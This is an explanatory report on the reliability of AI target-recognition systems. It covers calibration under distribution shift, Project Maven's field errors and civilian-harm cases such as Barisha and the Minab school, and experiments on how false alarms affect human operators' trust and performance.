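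If Simpson's two figures were the program's average confidence and its accuracy, its calibration error in the Air Force test was at least 0.65.

A change in how common targets are can ruin a detector's calibration even if targets and background look the same as before. If a detector is calibrated on a test set in which half of the objects are targets and then used where only one object in 100 is a target, a score of 0.8 means a 4% probability that the object is a target. A well-calibrated detector can still be useless. Where bombs are rare, a cargo scanner that gave every item a score of 0.01 would be almost perfectly calibrated, but it could not distinguish bombs from harmless cargo.

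The usual correction is temperature scaling. Engineers divide the raw scores by a single number, the temperature, before the softmax step. They choose the temperature that gives the best fit on labelled images kept out of training. A temperature of 2 lowers the confidence in "tank" from 0.88 to 0.73, and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 0.98. Scaling doesn't change which label has the highest score, so it can't correct a wrong label.

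Temperature scaling often fails under shift because engineers fit the temperature to familiar images. The detector in the table is nearly calibrated on familiar ground, so its temperature would be close to 1 and its calibration error on new ground would stay at about 0.5. Fitting the temperature to labelled images from the new ground would not solve the problem either. Only 40% of the most confident alarms there are real, but in a yes-or-no detector no temperature can lower a score from above 0.5 to below it.

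*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image networks on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud and other disturbances. On two of the datasets, the calibration error was about 0.02 on clear images. Under heavy cloud, it rose to 0.25 for networks first trained on everyday photographs and 0.44 for those first trained on satellite or aerial images. Temperature scaling did not counteract this increase. Another method roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

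Temperature scaling can also make results worse. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on one hospital dataset of chest X-rays and applied them to another, which raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers. The anti-drone detector in *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) was already well calibrated, and temperature scaling slightly increased its error, from 0.051 to 0.058.

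### Objects that are not on the list

A classifier with a fixed list of labels must divide its confidence among them, since softmax scores always add up to 1. If the labels are "tank", "armoured personnel carrier" and "artillery", a combine harvester that passes the prescreener will get one of those names. Engineers can add a "background" category, but it works only for objects that resemble the background examples in the training set. A high confidence threshold offers limited protection, because lookalikes can score close to 1. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) gives the example of an unfamiliar aircraft variant that looks like a C-47 transport.

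Shaya found a related problem with incomplete training sets. The networks trained on images of 40 vehicles at one radar angle, but only 30 of them at the angle used in the test. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the networks misidentified 89.5% of the images of the other ten vehicles as one of the 30. They identified those ten correctly only 9% of the time, compared with 22% when no vehicle had training images at the test angle. Shaya suggests that the networks had learned to treat the angle itself as a sign of the 30 vehicles. They identified the 30 correctly 69% of the time, so a user might not notice the problem.

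A system could instead refer unfamiliar objects to a person. To test this, Awais and colleagues left one type of ship out of training and measured how often a randomly chosen ship of that type received a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one. Chance would give 50%. When the score was based on low softmax confidence, the obvious warning sign, the rate was 42% to 75%, depending on the ship type and the dataset. A score based on how far an image's features were from those of the training images reached 88% for tankers in one dataset but only 48% for tankers in the other. Each figure is for the best of six networks, which engineers could not identify without examples of the unknown ship.

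Setting aside low-confidence outputs does not catch errors made with high confidence. In the heaviest cloud that Lehmann and colleagues simulated, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the networks' confidence scores were still so high that this filter would have passed nearly every image.

Shaya proposes a rule based on the angle of each new image, which is available to the system, rather than on the model's confidence. The system would compare that angle with those in the training set and send the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This rule could have flagged the near-vertical images in the Air Force test, but it cannot detect a new kind of truck seen from a familiar angle.

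### How far remedies go

Better training can recover much of the loss. *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* (Moore, Hurt and Malof, 2026) used sonar images from three regions of seafloor and always tested networks on a region left out of their training. It scored each network by average precision, which summarises PPV over all thresholds on a scale from 0 to 100. Two small networks from earlier research scored 55 and 57. A larger one, Swin-Base, did no better when trained on sonar images alone, scoring 52. Its score rose to 76 when it was first trained on a large set of everyday photographs, and to 85 when the researchers also zoomed and rotated the training images and adjusted other settings.

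These scores come from a test with about seven targets for every 30 pieces of clutter. A larger set that the team used to monitor training had one target for every 159 non-targets. By Bayes' rule, a detector with a PPV of 90% on the first mix would have a PPV of about 20% on the second.

Synthetic images can supply views that nobody has photographed. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025), a project of Carnegie Mellon University and the Army Research Laboratory, Fang, Jeon and colleagues used generative AI to make labelled aerial images. Training with these images improved the detectors' average precision in new regions by 4% to 23%, compared with training only on the original region. But *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) found that synthetic drone images differed from real ones in how common each type of object was,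 how densely objects were packed and how large they appeared. A PPV measured on synthetic images may therefore be wrong for real ones.

Engineers can also alter real training images. Li and colleagues varied the brightness, shape and size of infrared targets, and the contrast and noise of their backgrounds. On one unseen dataset, this cut wrongly flagged pixels from 31 to 13 per million and raised the probability of detection (Pd) from 97% to nearly 100%. *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) introduced a redesigned network that cut wrongly flagged pixels from 112 to 42 per million on another dataset and raised Pd from 87% to 90%. But Li and colleagues measured the older network at 56 per million on the same dataset, so much of that improvement may depend on how each team trained the older network.

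A second sensor helps most if it fails for different reasons than the first. A painted decoy may fool a camera but appear cold in infrared, whereas fog or rain can degrade both. *Fusion Meets Diverse Conditions* (2025) provides data for testing such combinations, with 13,353 pairs of visible and infrared images taken by drones at many altitudes and angles and in different seasons. It does not report how many false alarms the second sensor prevents.

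Tracking an object over several video frames removes errors that come and go. Suppose a detector has a Pd of 0.90 and a Pfa of 0.05 in each frame, and the system raises an alarm only if the detector flags the same object in at least three of five frames. If the errors in different frames were independent, Pd would rise to 0.99 and Pfa would fall to about 0.001. Errors caused by sensor noise are nearly independent, but errors caused by a warm rock are not, because the rock looks much the same in every frame. A detector that mistakes it for a vehicle once will probably do so all five times.

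## How often have fielded targeting systems been wrong?

The best public evidence comes from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video and satellite images. More than half of its early detections were wrong. Later results vary widely with the terrain and what the testers counted. Most of the figures come from interviews by Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote *Project Maven* (2026), rather than published test reports, and few are defined.

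### Maven's first deployments

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) reports that the team installed the software that December at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia that housed US special forces. The developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the training data should have covered similar landscapes.

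The special operators found the software useless and disconnected it, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. The Economist's review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), says the software labelled clouds as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan the next year, mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

With help from a contractor, the operators later found some use for the system. During a live raid, it detected someone hiding in bushes whom no one watching the video had seen. But more than half of its detections were still wrong, so its PPV was below 0.5. That error rate can be acceptable when a missed gunman could kill a soldier.

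Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), a press report from the time, gave a better impression. It described a trial in the Middle East that same month that used video from a small ScanEagle drone. The software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% after just over a week and several updates.

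Both accounts could be accurate, because the trials took place in different regions and may have measured different things. Suppose a drone films 100 real objects. The software detects all of them and labels 80 correctly, but it also raises 100 false alarms on clouds and rocks. It has labelled 80% of the real objects correctly, but only 80 of its 200 detections are correct, so its PPV is 0.40.

### What the later figures measure

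Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018. Google, an early contractor, decided not to renew its contract after employees protested, and the software company Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which shows detections on a map alongside other intelligence. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used this system to send Ukrainian forces the locations of possible targets, up to 267 a day. Manson explains in an interview that the models were not adapted to snow or tanks at first (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*). Engineers gathered more satellite images and retrained the models overnight.

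In 2024, Bloomberg reported a comparison between Maven and human analysts. Manson's book adds figures from several other places. Some of its figures for unfamiliar terrain also appear in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Intercept.

| Setting | Reported result | Probable measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
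| First models, new terrain | "Detection accuracy" below 30%, at times below 10% | Pd or PPV | Bot Mutiny |
| Afghanistan | 70% success | Not defined | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines, same models | 30% success | Not defined | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Comparison reported in 2024 | About 60% correct, against 84% for human analysts; lower in snow | Share of objects identified correctly | Bloomberg |
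| Ukraine, long after deployment | Ten incorrect detections per square kilometre | False alarm rate | *Point, click, destroy* |

The drop between Afghanistan and the Philippines is a case of distribution shift. The models had to find people against thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Without a definition of success, it is unclear whether they missed more people in the jungle, raised more false alarms, or both.

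The 2024 comparison is the only one here with a human baseline. Analysts were wrong about 16% of the time, and Maven two and a half times as often. Like the scores in some other tests of target recognition, these figures may not count false alarms. The comparison also leaves out speed, which is the main reason for using the software.

The Ukrainian figure is the most informative about false alarms, and it is very high. If Maven searched 100 square kilometres containing 50 military vehicles and found them all, it would also raise 1,000 false alarms, for a PPV of about 5%. Those false alarms alone would be nearly four times the number of locations the corps passed on in its busiest day. Unless the corps searched only a very small area, analysts or checks against other data must have removed most of the false alarms before anyone in Ukraine saw the list.

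Some of the newest evidence concerns software that runs aboard the weapon. Manson said in March 2026 that engineers had used images of Chinese ships to adapt Maven's algorithms for drones. Manson said the software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but gave no percentage.

### The vehicle at Barisha

A correct detection can still lead to a wrong strike. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was aimed at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

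The attack killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. It blew off the right arm of their friend Barakat and partly disabled his left hand. Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that the three were going home after a day's work at an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. Shabibi reports that Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

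The alarm was correct as a vehicle detection, since there was a vehicle on the road. The decision to attack also required judging that the people inside were hostile, and nothing in the published accounts indicates that Maven made that judgement. If Barakat's account is right, the error was in identifying the people as hostile, and even a perfect vehicle detector would have raised the same alarm.

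The alarm also gave the commander little reason to think the vehicle was hostile, because a vehicle detector flags a labourer's car as readily as a fighter's. Any evidence of hostility had to come from elsewhere, such as how the vehicle moved, and the public record doesn't show what evidence the commander had.

Maven still contributed to the outcome, because without the alarm the commander might not have known about the vehicle. When software finds more objects, people have to make more judgements about who is in them, often in the middle of a raid.

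### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Supporters of Maven argue that better detection should make strikes safer for civilians. Shabibi tested this claim in a November 2026 article for The Intercept and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. The article compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 and the two years after. The figures in the first three rows below are from Bot Mutiny, and the last row is derived from them.

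| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the extra deaths come from the extra strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike.

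That higher rate could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the risk that a strike harmed civilians had not changed, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in four.

Even without Maven, other changes in 2017 could have caused the increase by raising the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This loosened rules that had required US forces there to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on more of the work. To separate the effect of these changes from Maven's, researchers would need to compare Somalia with a place where the rules changed but Maven did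 not arrive.

It is also unclear which strikes involved Maven, because the Pentagon rarely discloses this. The Intercept concedes that AI's role is nearly impossible to establish from so few known cases. The special operators in Somalia disconnected the software at first, so the "after" period includes time when nobody was using it.

The counts are uncertain. Airwars grades each report by the strength of its sources. Its *US Forces in Somalia* gives a running total of 91 to 167 civilian deaths from incidents that US forces confirmed or that at least two credible sources reported. Incidents with a single source add 89 to 98. An analysis republished by Hiiraan Online argues that Airwars also counts strikes by other forces as American. This would distort the comparison only if the mistake became more or less common after 2017, which is possible because several forces fight in Somalia and their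 activity changes.

The figures therefore don't show that Maven caused civilian deaths. They also give little support to the claim that it prevented them, although the totals could hide lives the software saved if looser rules led to more deaths. Palantir told The Intercept and Airwars that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the published part of its reply contains no data.

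### Iran and the Minab school

The United States used Maven on a much larger scale in its 2026 war with Iran. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bateman and Manson report that it had hit about 6,000 after ten days and 7,800 by 27 March. *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) reports more than 12,000 by early April.

Central Command told Manson that AI had cut some steps in the process from days or hours to seconds. Manson's reporting identified the system as Maven, which combines image detection with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude speeds up parts of the work other than finding targets in images. Manson cautioned that the number of strikes may not be due to AI, since the United States had the aircraft and missiles to strike many targets anyway.

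These totals include targets that US forces struck but not alarms that people rejected, so they can't be used to calculate a PPV. Even a 1% error rate across 12,000 targets would mean that US forces struck about 120 wrong targets.

One of the targets was certainly wrong. On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

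*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed human analysts and outdated information for the strike, though many critics suspected AI. They said that the compound was probably on a list of targets that the United States had built over decades. Analysts either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Military lawyers review the list, and other staff recheck each target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Working from old information, these reviewers would have had little reason to doubt that the building was military.

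On this account, the Minab error came from an outdated database entry, not from a detector's false alarm. AI mostly helps the US military find unknown or moving targets, whereas this building had a fixed location and was already on file. The error resembles distribution shift because the label "military compound" may have been right when someone entered it, but became wrong when the building's use changed.

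AI may still have played an indirect part. Software that speeds up planning can leave reviewers less time per target, and nobody outside the military knows how long they spent on this one. Albergotti's account relies largely on unnamed sources, who describe how such targets normally reach the list but give no record of how this one did. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

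Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake. Image software could have spotted the new wall and the separate entrance, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Such a check could plausibly have helped, but it would also raise false alarms. Over ten years, many military sites gain a wall or a gate, and only a few of those changes mean that a building has become a school. Reviewers would need time to investigate each change.

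### Fast plans, some of them unworkable

A decision-support system can also be wrong when all the detections it relies on are correct. In DASH-2, a 2025 exercise, the US Air Force tested software that recommends plans of attack. The software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, but some were unworkable. Human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three.

An unworkable plan differs from a false alarm because the target may be real and only the proposed response wrong, but an officer has to check both. If checking each plan took two minutes, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the human staff took to write three. The software saves time only if officers can reject bad plans quickly or check only the first few.

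The speed figures do not show that software plans worse than people, because human staff also write bad plans under pressure. A fair comparison would have the same judges grade both sets of plans without knowing which ones the software produced.

### Could the software prevent mistakes?

Maven's supporters point out that people make mistakes too. In one of their examples, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view as US forces were about to launch a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second, according to *Point, click, destroy*.

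Other claims are about strikes in which Maven had no part. In 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, a US drone strike killed ten Afghan civilians. One member of the Maven team wrote that the civilians would have lived if the Pentagon had put AI on drone cameras sooner. Another, who had seen US forces fire on their own side in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot. Kraus reports both claims, along with a Google engineer's complaint that people always say AI will save lives but don't specify how. The engineer had opposed the project.

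The shepherd case shows how software could save a life, by detecting a person so that the crew holds fire. It is good evidence that software can be faster than a tired analyst, but it is only one video, which the team chose after the event. Maven mistook trees for people in Afghanistan, and a crew that also received dozens of these false warnings would have to decide which warnings to believe. Judging the benefit would require Maven's probability of detection (Pd) and false alarm rate for people in this kind of video.

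The benefit also depends on what the crew does with a detection. In the shepherd's case, finding a person was a reason not to fire, but at Barisha, detecting what people had missed led to an attack. A detector that finds more people and vehicles will protect civilians only if its users treat an unidentified person as a possible civilian.

The claims about Kabul and friendly fire are harder to assess because software can correct only some kinds of error. It might have helped if the people involved had overlooked someone or something in the images, but much less if they saw everything and misjudged who it was. Automation also does not rule out friendly fire. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet after the battery's own software had classified the jet as a missile.

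Kraus also argues that faster targeting could lead commanders to order more strikes, even if each strike became more accurate. If software halved civilian deaths per strike but the number of strikes tripled, total civilian deaths would rise by 50%.

### What secrecy hides

To find out whether Maven makes strikes more or less accurate, researchers would need to know, for each strike, whether the software raised an alarm, what label it gave, whether a person agreed and who was there. They would also need records of the alarms that people rejected and the strikes that went ahead without AI. The number of US strikes that Maven has aided is classified. Marcus argues in *Is AI already killing people by accident?* that nobody will really know whether AI is helping or hurting until the military carries out empirical studies of collateral damage.

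The Pentagon could publish some of this without exposing how the models work. For strikes in the same region and under the same rules, it could release the share that reportedly harmed civilians, with separate figures for strikes with and without an AI detection. This would deal with the largest weakness in the Somalia comparison.

Even the military's own records may not establish who was killed. On 2 February 2020, US Africa Command struck near the Somali town of Jilib and announced that it had killed one terrorist and no civilians. The Intercept (2020) reported that a Somali media outlet had identified the dead person as Nurto Kusow, a 17-year-old girl. Across 31 cases in Somalia, Airwars estimated that US forces had killed between 71 and 139 civilians, while the command acknowledged two. If the military's records count strikes like the one at Jilib as successes, an error rate calculated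 from them will be too low, even if nobody hides anything.

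## What do repeated false alarms do to operators?

Repeated false alarms usually make people slower to act on an alarm, and an operator with a poor aid can do worse than one with no aid. But the effect varies widely. In some experiments, people answered nearly every alarm no matter how many were false, or trusted an aid with many false alarms as much as one with few. The effect depends largely on how easily people can check an alarm and how many are real.

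### What false alarms should change

Joachim Meyer, who worked on the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, proposed the model that separates compliance from reliance. In this model, a sensible operator's compliance depends on the system's positive predictive value (PPV) and reliance depends on its negative predictive value (NPV), so false alarms should affect only compliance, and misses only reliance.

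Suppose Cazares's cargo scanner raised 1,000 false alarms instead of 500 but found just as many bombs. Its PPV would fall from 15% to 8%, while its NPV would stay at 99.9%. On Meyer's model, staff should trust the scanner's alarms less but keep loading unflagged crates unopened.

After many false alarms, operators may respond late or stop responding. Researchers call this loss of compliance the "cry wolf" effect. Some loss of compliance is reasonable, because a lower PPV makes each alarm weaker evidence, but it does harm when operators stop checking alarms that are still worth checking. If a missed bomb is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, for example, the crate is worth opening when the chance of a bomb is above about 0.1%, and an 8% chance is about 80 times that.

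### An aid that was wrong in four of every nine alarms

Dixon and colleagues tested whether false alarms affect only compliance and misses affect only reliance. In their study, 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Students had to combine a bar showing thousands with a needle showing hundreds, then compare the result with a safe range that changed every 30 seconds.

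Each student completed 20 practice trials and then 80 test trials, and the gauge showed a failure in half of the test trials. One group had no aid, and the other three had an aid that gave a spoken alert. The experimenters told students in advance which kind of error their aid would make. After every trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student's answer was right.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
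|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Misses | – | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Correct silences | – | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| PPV | – | 1 | 0.56 | 1 |
| NPV | – | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Students' sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average response time to failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |

Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person tells failures from normal readings. To calculate it, researchers convert the person's detection rate (Pd) and false-alarm rate (Pfa) into standard deviations on a bell curve and subtract the false-alarm value from the detection value. Guessing gives 0, while a Pd of 0.90 with a Pfa of 0.10 gives about 2.6.

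Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials, but students who used the false-alarm-prone aid detected failures significantly less well than students with no aid. Students who used the miss-prone aid did not differ significantly from the unaided group.

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid agreed with 93% of its true alarms, but took 1.69 seconds to do so, compared with 0.37 seconds for students with the miss-prone aid, whose alarms were always right. Dixon and colleagues attribute the delay to double-checking the gauge. Students still agreed with 35% of the false alarms, or about 11 of the 32, so the checks often failed. These errors account for most of the fall in sensitivity. The agreement rates imply that both groups found more than 90% of the real failures, but that the false-alarm-prone group reported a failure in about 30% of the trials that had none, compared with 18% for the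 miss-prone group.

Reliance also fell, which Meyer's model does not predict. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded. Yet their tracking suffered even in the opening seconds of a trial, before any alert or failure. The average tracking error was 243 with this aid and 182 with the miss-prone one, although that difference could be due to chance. The technical report gives 131 with the perfect aid and 98 with no aid, but it also describes tracking as slightly better with the perfect aid, so the two figures are probably swapped. Either way, the group with the false-alarm-prone aid had the worst tracking of the four.

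### Why people stop trusting the silence

The alerts themselves may have been part of the problem, because a sudden voice pulls attention away from a joystick task. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of 80 trials, compared with 40 for the perfect aid and 8 for the miss-prone one. Dixon and colleagues also suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and conclude that the aid is bad at everything. Another possibility is that students looked at the gauge early so that they could judge the next alert faster. Dixon and colleagues doubt this, since these students answered later than those in the other groups. But with an alert due in nine trials out of ten, looking ahead would have been sensible even if it saved little time.

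The experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues makes the second explanation less likely, at least in its simple form. They had 60 students search blurred images for the digit 3. Before every aided image, the students saw either a red cue signalling a threat or a green cue signalling safety, and both kinds of cue were sometimes wrong. After each answer, they learned whether it was correct, so a miss was as visible as a false alarm.

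False alarms still reduced reliance on green cues. Students relied on green cues when 95% of the red cues were right, but showed no measurable reliance on them when only 75% of the red cues were right, although 90% of the green cues were right in both groups. Lowering the share of correct green cues from 95% to 75% had no detectable effect on how students responded to red ones. With only 15 students in each group, the study could have missed a small effect.

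Another possible reason, according to Wiczorek and colleagues, is that people fear missing a target more than raising a false alarm. They may therefore stop relying on silence as soon as they have any reason to doubt the system. This caution hurt their performance, as students in all four groups would have done better by following every cue. In the last block of trials, their sensitivity averaged 1.46 with the two weaker aids and 2.39 with the two stronger ones. Following every cue would have given 1.93 and 3.03.

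### More false alarms but the same trust

Navies use target recognition software to mark possible mines in sonar images of the seabed. Designers usually give it a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) tested how people respond to this choice. The study gave 70 adults, mostly students, sonar images with artificial mines added. Each person worked through 100 images with the software set to a lower probability of false alarm, 100 with it set to a higher one, and two blocks of 50 without it. Half the images in every block contained a mine.

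| | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mines that the aid marked | 39 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Empty images that it wrongly marked | 6 of 50 (Pfa 12%) | 12 of 50 (Pfa 24%) |
| PPV in the experiment | 39 ÷ 45 = 0.87 | 45 ÷ 57 = 0.79 |
| NPV in the experiment | 44 ÷ 55 = 0.80 | 38 ÷ 43 = 0.88 |
| PPV if one image in 100 held a mine | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| PPV if one image in 1,000 held a mine | 0.006 | 0.004 |

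Doubling the number of false alarms did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the aid. One likely reason is that the higher setting also cut misses from 11 to 5, so the aid was right 83% of the time at both settings. Another is that participants received no feedback during these blocks, and a novice who cannot tell a rock from a mine may not know that an alarm was false. In a 2023 mine-detection experiment, volunteers received advice from a person and an automated aid at the same time, and the aid's false-alarm rate also did not affect trust in the automation.

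The change in PPV was also small, from 0.87 to 0.79, which means that one alarm in five was false rather than one in seven or eight. Dixon and colleagues compared an aid whose alarms were false nearly half the time with aids whose alarms were never false, so their experiment was much more likely to produce a cry-wolf effect.

The aid gave practised people no advantage. Participants judged 70% of the images correctly in their first unaided block and 84% in their second. With the aid, they judged 81% correctly at the lower setting and 82% at the higher one. Most of the improvement over the first unaided block came from practice, so a comparison with that block alone would have made the aid look much more useful than it was. At the higher setting, people's sensitivity and their confidence in their own ability were significantly lower than in the second unaided block.

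All these results come from a task in which half the images held a mine. At the higher setting, participants saw nearly four true alarms for every false one. If only one image in 100 held a mine, the same aid would raise about 26 false alarms for each real mine it marked at the higher setting, and about 15 at the lower. An operator might work for hours without seeing a true alarm. People who trust an aid with a PPV of 0.79 may well feel differently about one with a PPV of 0.04, and the experiment cannot show whether they would keep checking its alarms.

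### Telling people the setting

Knocton and colleagues told half of the participants whether the aid was at its high or low setting, what share of false alarms to expect, and that a higher setting might find more mines. The informed participants trusted the aid somewhat more than the others did.

Informed participants also answered more consistently. Uninformed participants reported more mines when the aid marked more images, although the share of images with a mine had not changed. The informed group's readiness to report a mine stayed about the same at both settings, which suggests that they made some allowance for the extra false alarms. This did not help them find mines, however, since their sensitivity was no better than the uninformed group's. Their higher trust is therefore weak evidence that they used the aid better.

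The message was also ambiguous. The script told people to expect a false alarm on 24% or 12% "of the trials", but these were percentages of the images without a mine, so false alarms occurred in only 12% or 6% of all trials.

Even a correct statement of Pfa can mislead people about how many of the alarms they see are false. In this experiment, Pfa was 24% and 21% of alarms were false, but the two figures were close only by coincidence. If one image in 100 held a mine, 96% of alarms would be false at the same Pfa. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future experiments should instead tell people the PPV, which is the share of alarms that are correct. But someone would have to estimate how common mines are in each area and update the PPV when the ship moves.

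### When checking an alarm is cheap

People have little reason to ignore an alarm they can check at a glance. *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton) describes a Naval Research Laboratory experiment in which 60 students played a mining game. They earned three minerals a second by keeping the mouse on a moving drill. A chime sounded when a cart in a hidden window might be full. Students earned another 100 minerals for sending a full cart but lost 50 if they sent it too early.

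The four groups used aids with the same sensitivity but different thresholds. The aids ranged from one that detected 91% of full carts with a Pfa of 15% to one that detected 67% with a Pfa of 3%. Students opened the window after about 97% of chimes, with no significant difference between the groups. Those whose aid gave the most false alarms didn't respond more slowly.

The rewards explain why. A four-second check meant 12 fewer minerals, so it was worth making if more than 12% of the chimes were real, and more than half were real in every group. Zuniga and colleagues also built a simulated player that learned only from rewards and stored no memories of the aid's past errors. Its rate of checking the cart after a chime closely matched the students' rate in each group. People may answer alarms because checking earns them more, whether or not they trust the aid.

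Opening a window is also a weaker form of compliance than accepting an alarm. A student who checked every chime could still decide that the cart wasn't full. Dixon and colleagues' students had to work out a difficult reading while tracking a target, so each check took more effort and was more likely to go wrong. For a sonar operator, zooming in on a marked object may take seconds, but sending a vehicle or diver to inspect it takes much longer. An operator could check every alarm on the screen and still become reluctant to order inspections.

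### When false marks hide real targets

In a crowded scene, false alarms can interfere with the search for targets. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) simulated a display that places tank icons over a soldier's view. They asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in a series of grassland scenes. The system put some icons over houses for one group and left some tanks unmarked for the other. The share of icons that were correct in the first group, and of tanks that were marked in the second, ranged from 25% to 100%.

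Unmarked tanks did little harm to performance, because people searched for longer as the system missed more tanks and still found them. False icons made people miss real tanks, even though every real tank in those scenes had an icon. A fairly small share of false icons was enough to make people perform worse than they did with no icons. Overall, people shown false icons were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as people whose system left tanks unmarked, and twice as likely to click on something that was not a tank.

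The second of these results looks like the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. As more icons were false, people accepted more of them and spent less time on each scene. Monfort and colleagues suspect that the clutter overwhelmed people, who then partly gave up. People made both kinds of error more often when objects were distant, probably because they could not easily see whether an icon marked a tank or a house.

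The way the experimenters built the scenes may explain part of the difference between the groups. Each block had 36 marked or unmarked objects that counted towards the system's reliability. In the miss-prone group, all 36 were always tanks. In the false-alarm group, false icons replaced tanks, so the number of tanks fell from 36 at 100% reliability to 9 at 25%. People tend to end a search early when targets are rare, which alone could have made this group miss more tanks. A fairer test would keep the number of tanks fixed and add false icons.

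The two groups reported similar trust and workload at each level of reliability, so the damage was hard to see from their ratings. A soldier who could adjust such a display might choose a low threshold to be safe and not notice that it was causing misses.

### When the operator has other work

A busy operator cannot check everything, so a heavy workload should make false alarms more harmful. It also makes an aid's misses harder to compensate for. Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, studied the trade-off between false alarms and misses for the US Army. In their simulation, 24 students each acted as a tank gunner looking for enemy soldiers while operating or monitoring a robot vehicle and answering questions over the radio.

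A belt of vibrating units and a red dot on the screen showed the direction of possible enemies. In each 15-minute scenario, the false-alarm-prone aid cued all ten enemies and gave eight false alarms. The miss-prone aid cued only two enemies and gave no false alarms. The positive predictive values (PPVs) were therefore 0.56 and 1, as in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues.

Averaged over the three robot tasks, students found 66% of the enemies with the false-alarm-prone aid and 55% with the miss-prone one. But students who rated themselves good at controlling their attention did better with the miss-prone aid. They seem to have searched for enemies themselves and disregarded many cues from the false-alarm-prone aid. Students who rated themselves worse at this did better with the false-alarm-prone aid because they followed its cues. With the miss-prone aid, they apparently relied on cues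 that often didn't come.

The aids never cued civilians, so the share of civilians a student spotted showed how closely the student was watching the gunner's view. Students spotted an average of 36% with the false-alarm-prone aid and 49% with the miss-prone aid. Students with high attention ratings accounted for most of the difference. A gunner who spends time on false alarms may overlook people the system was never meant to detect.

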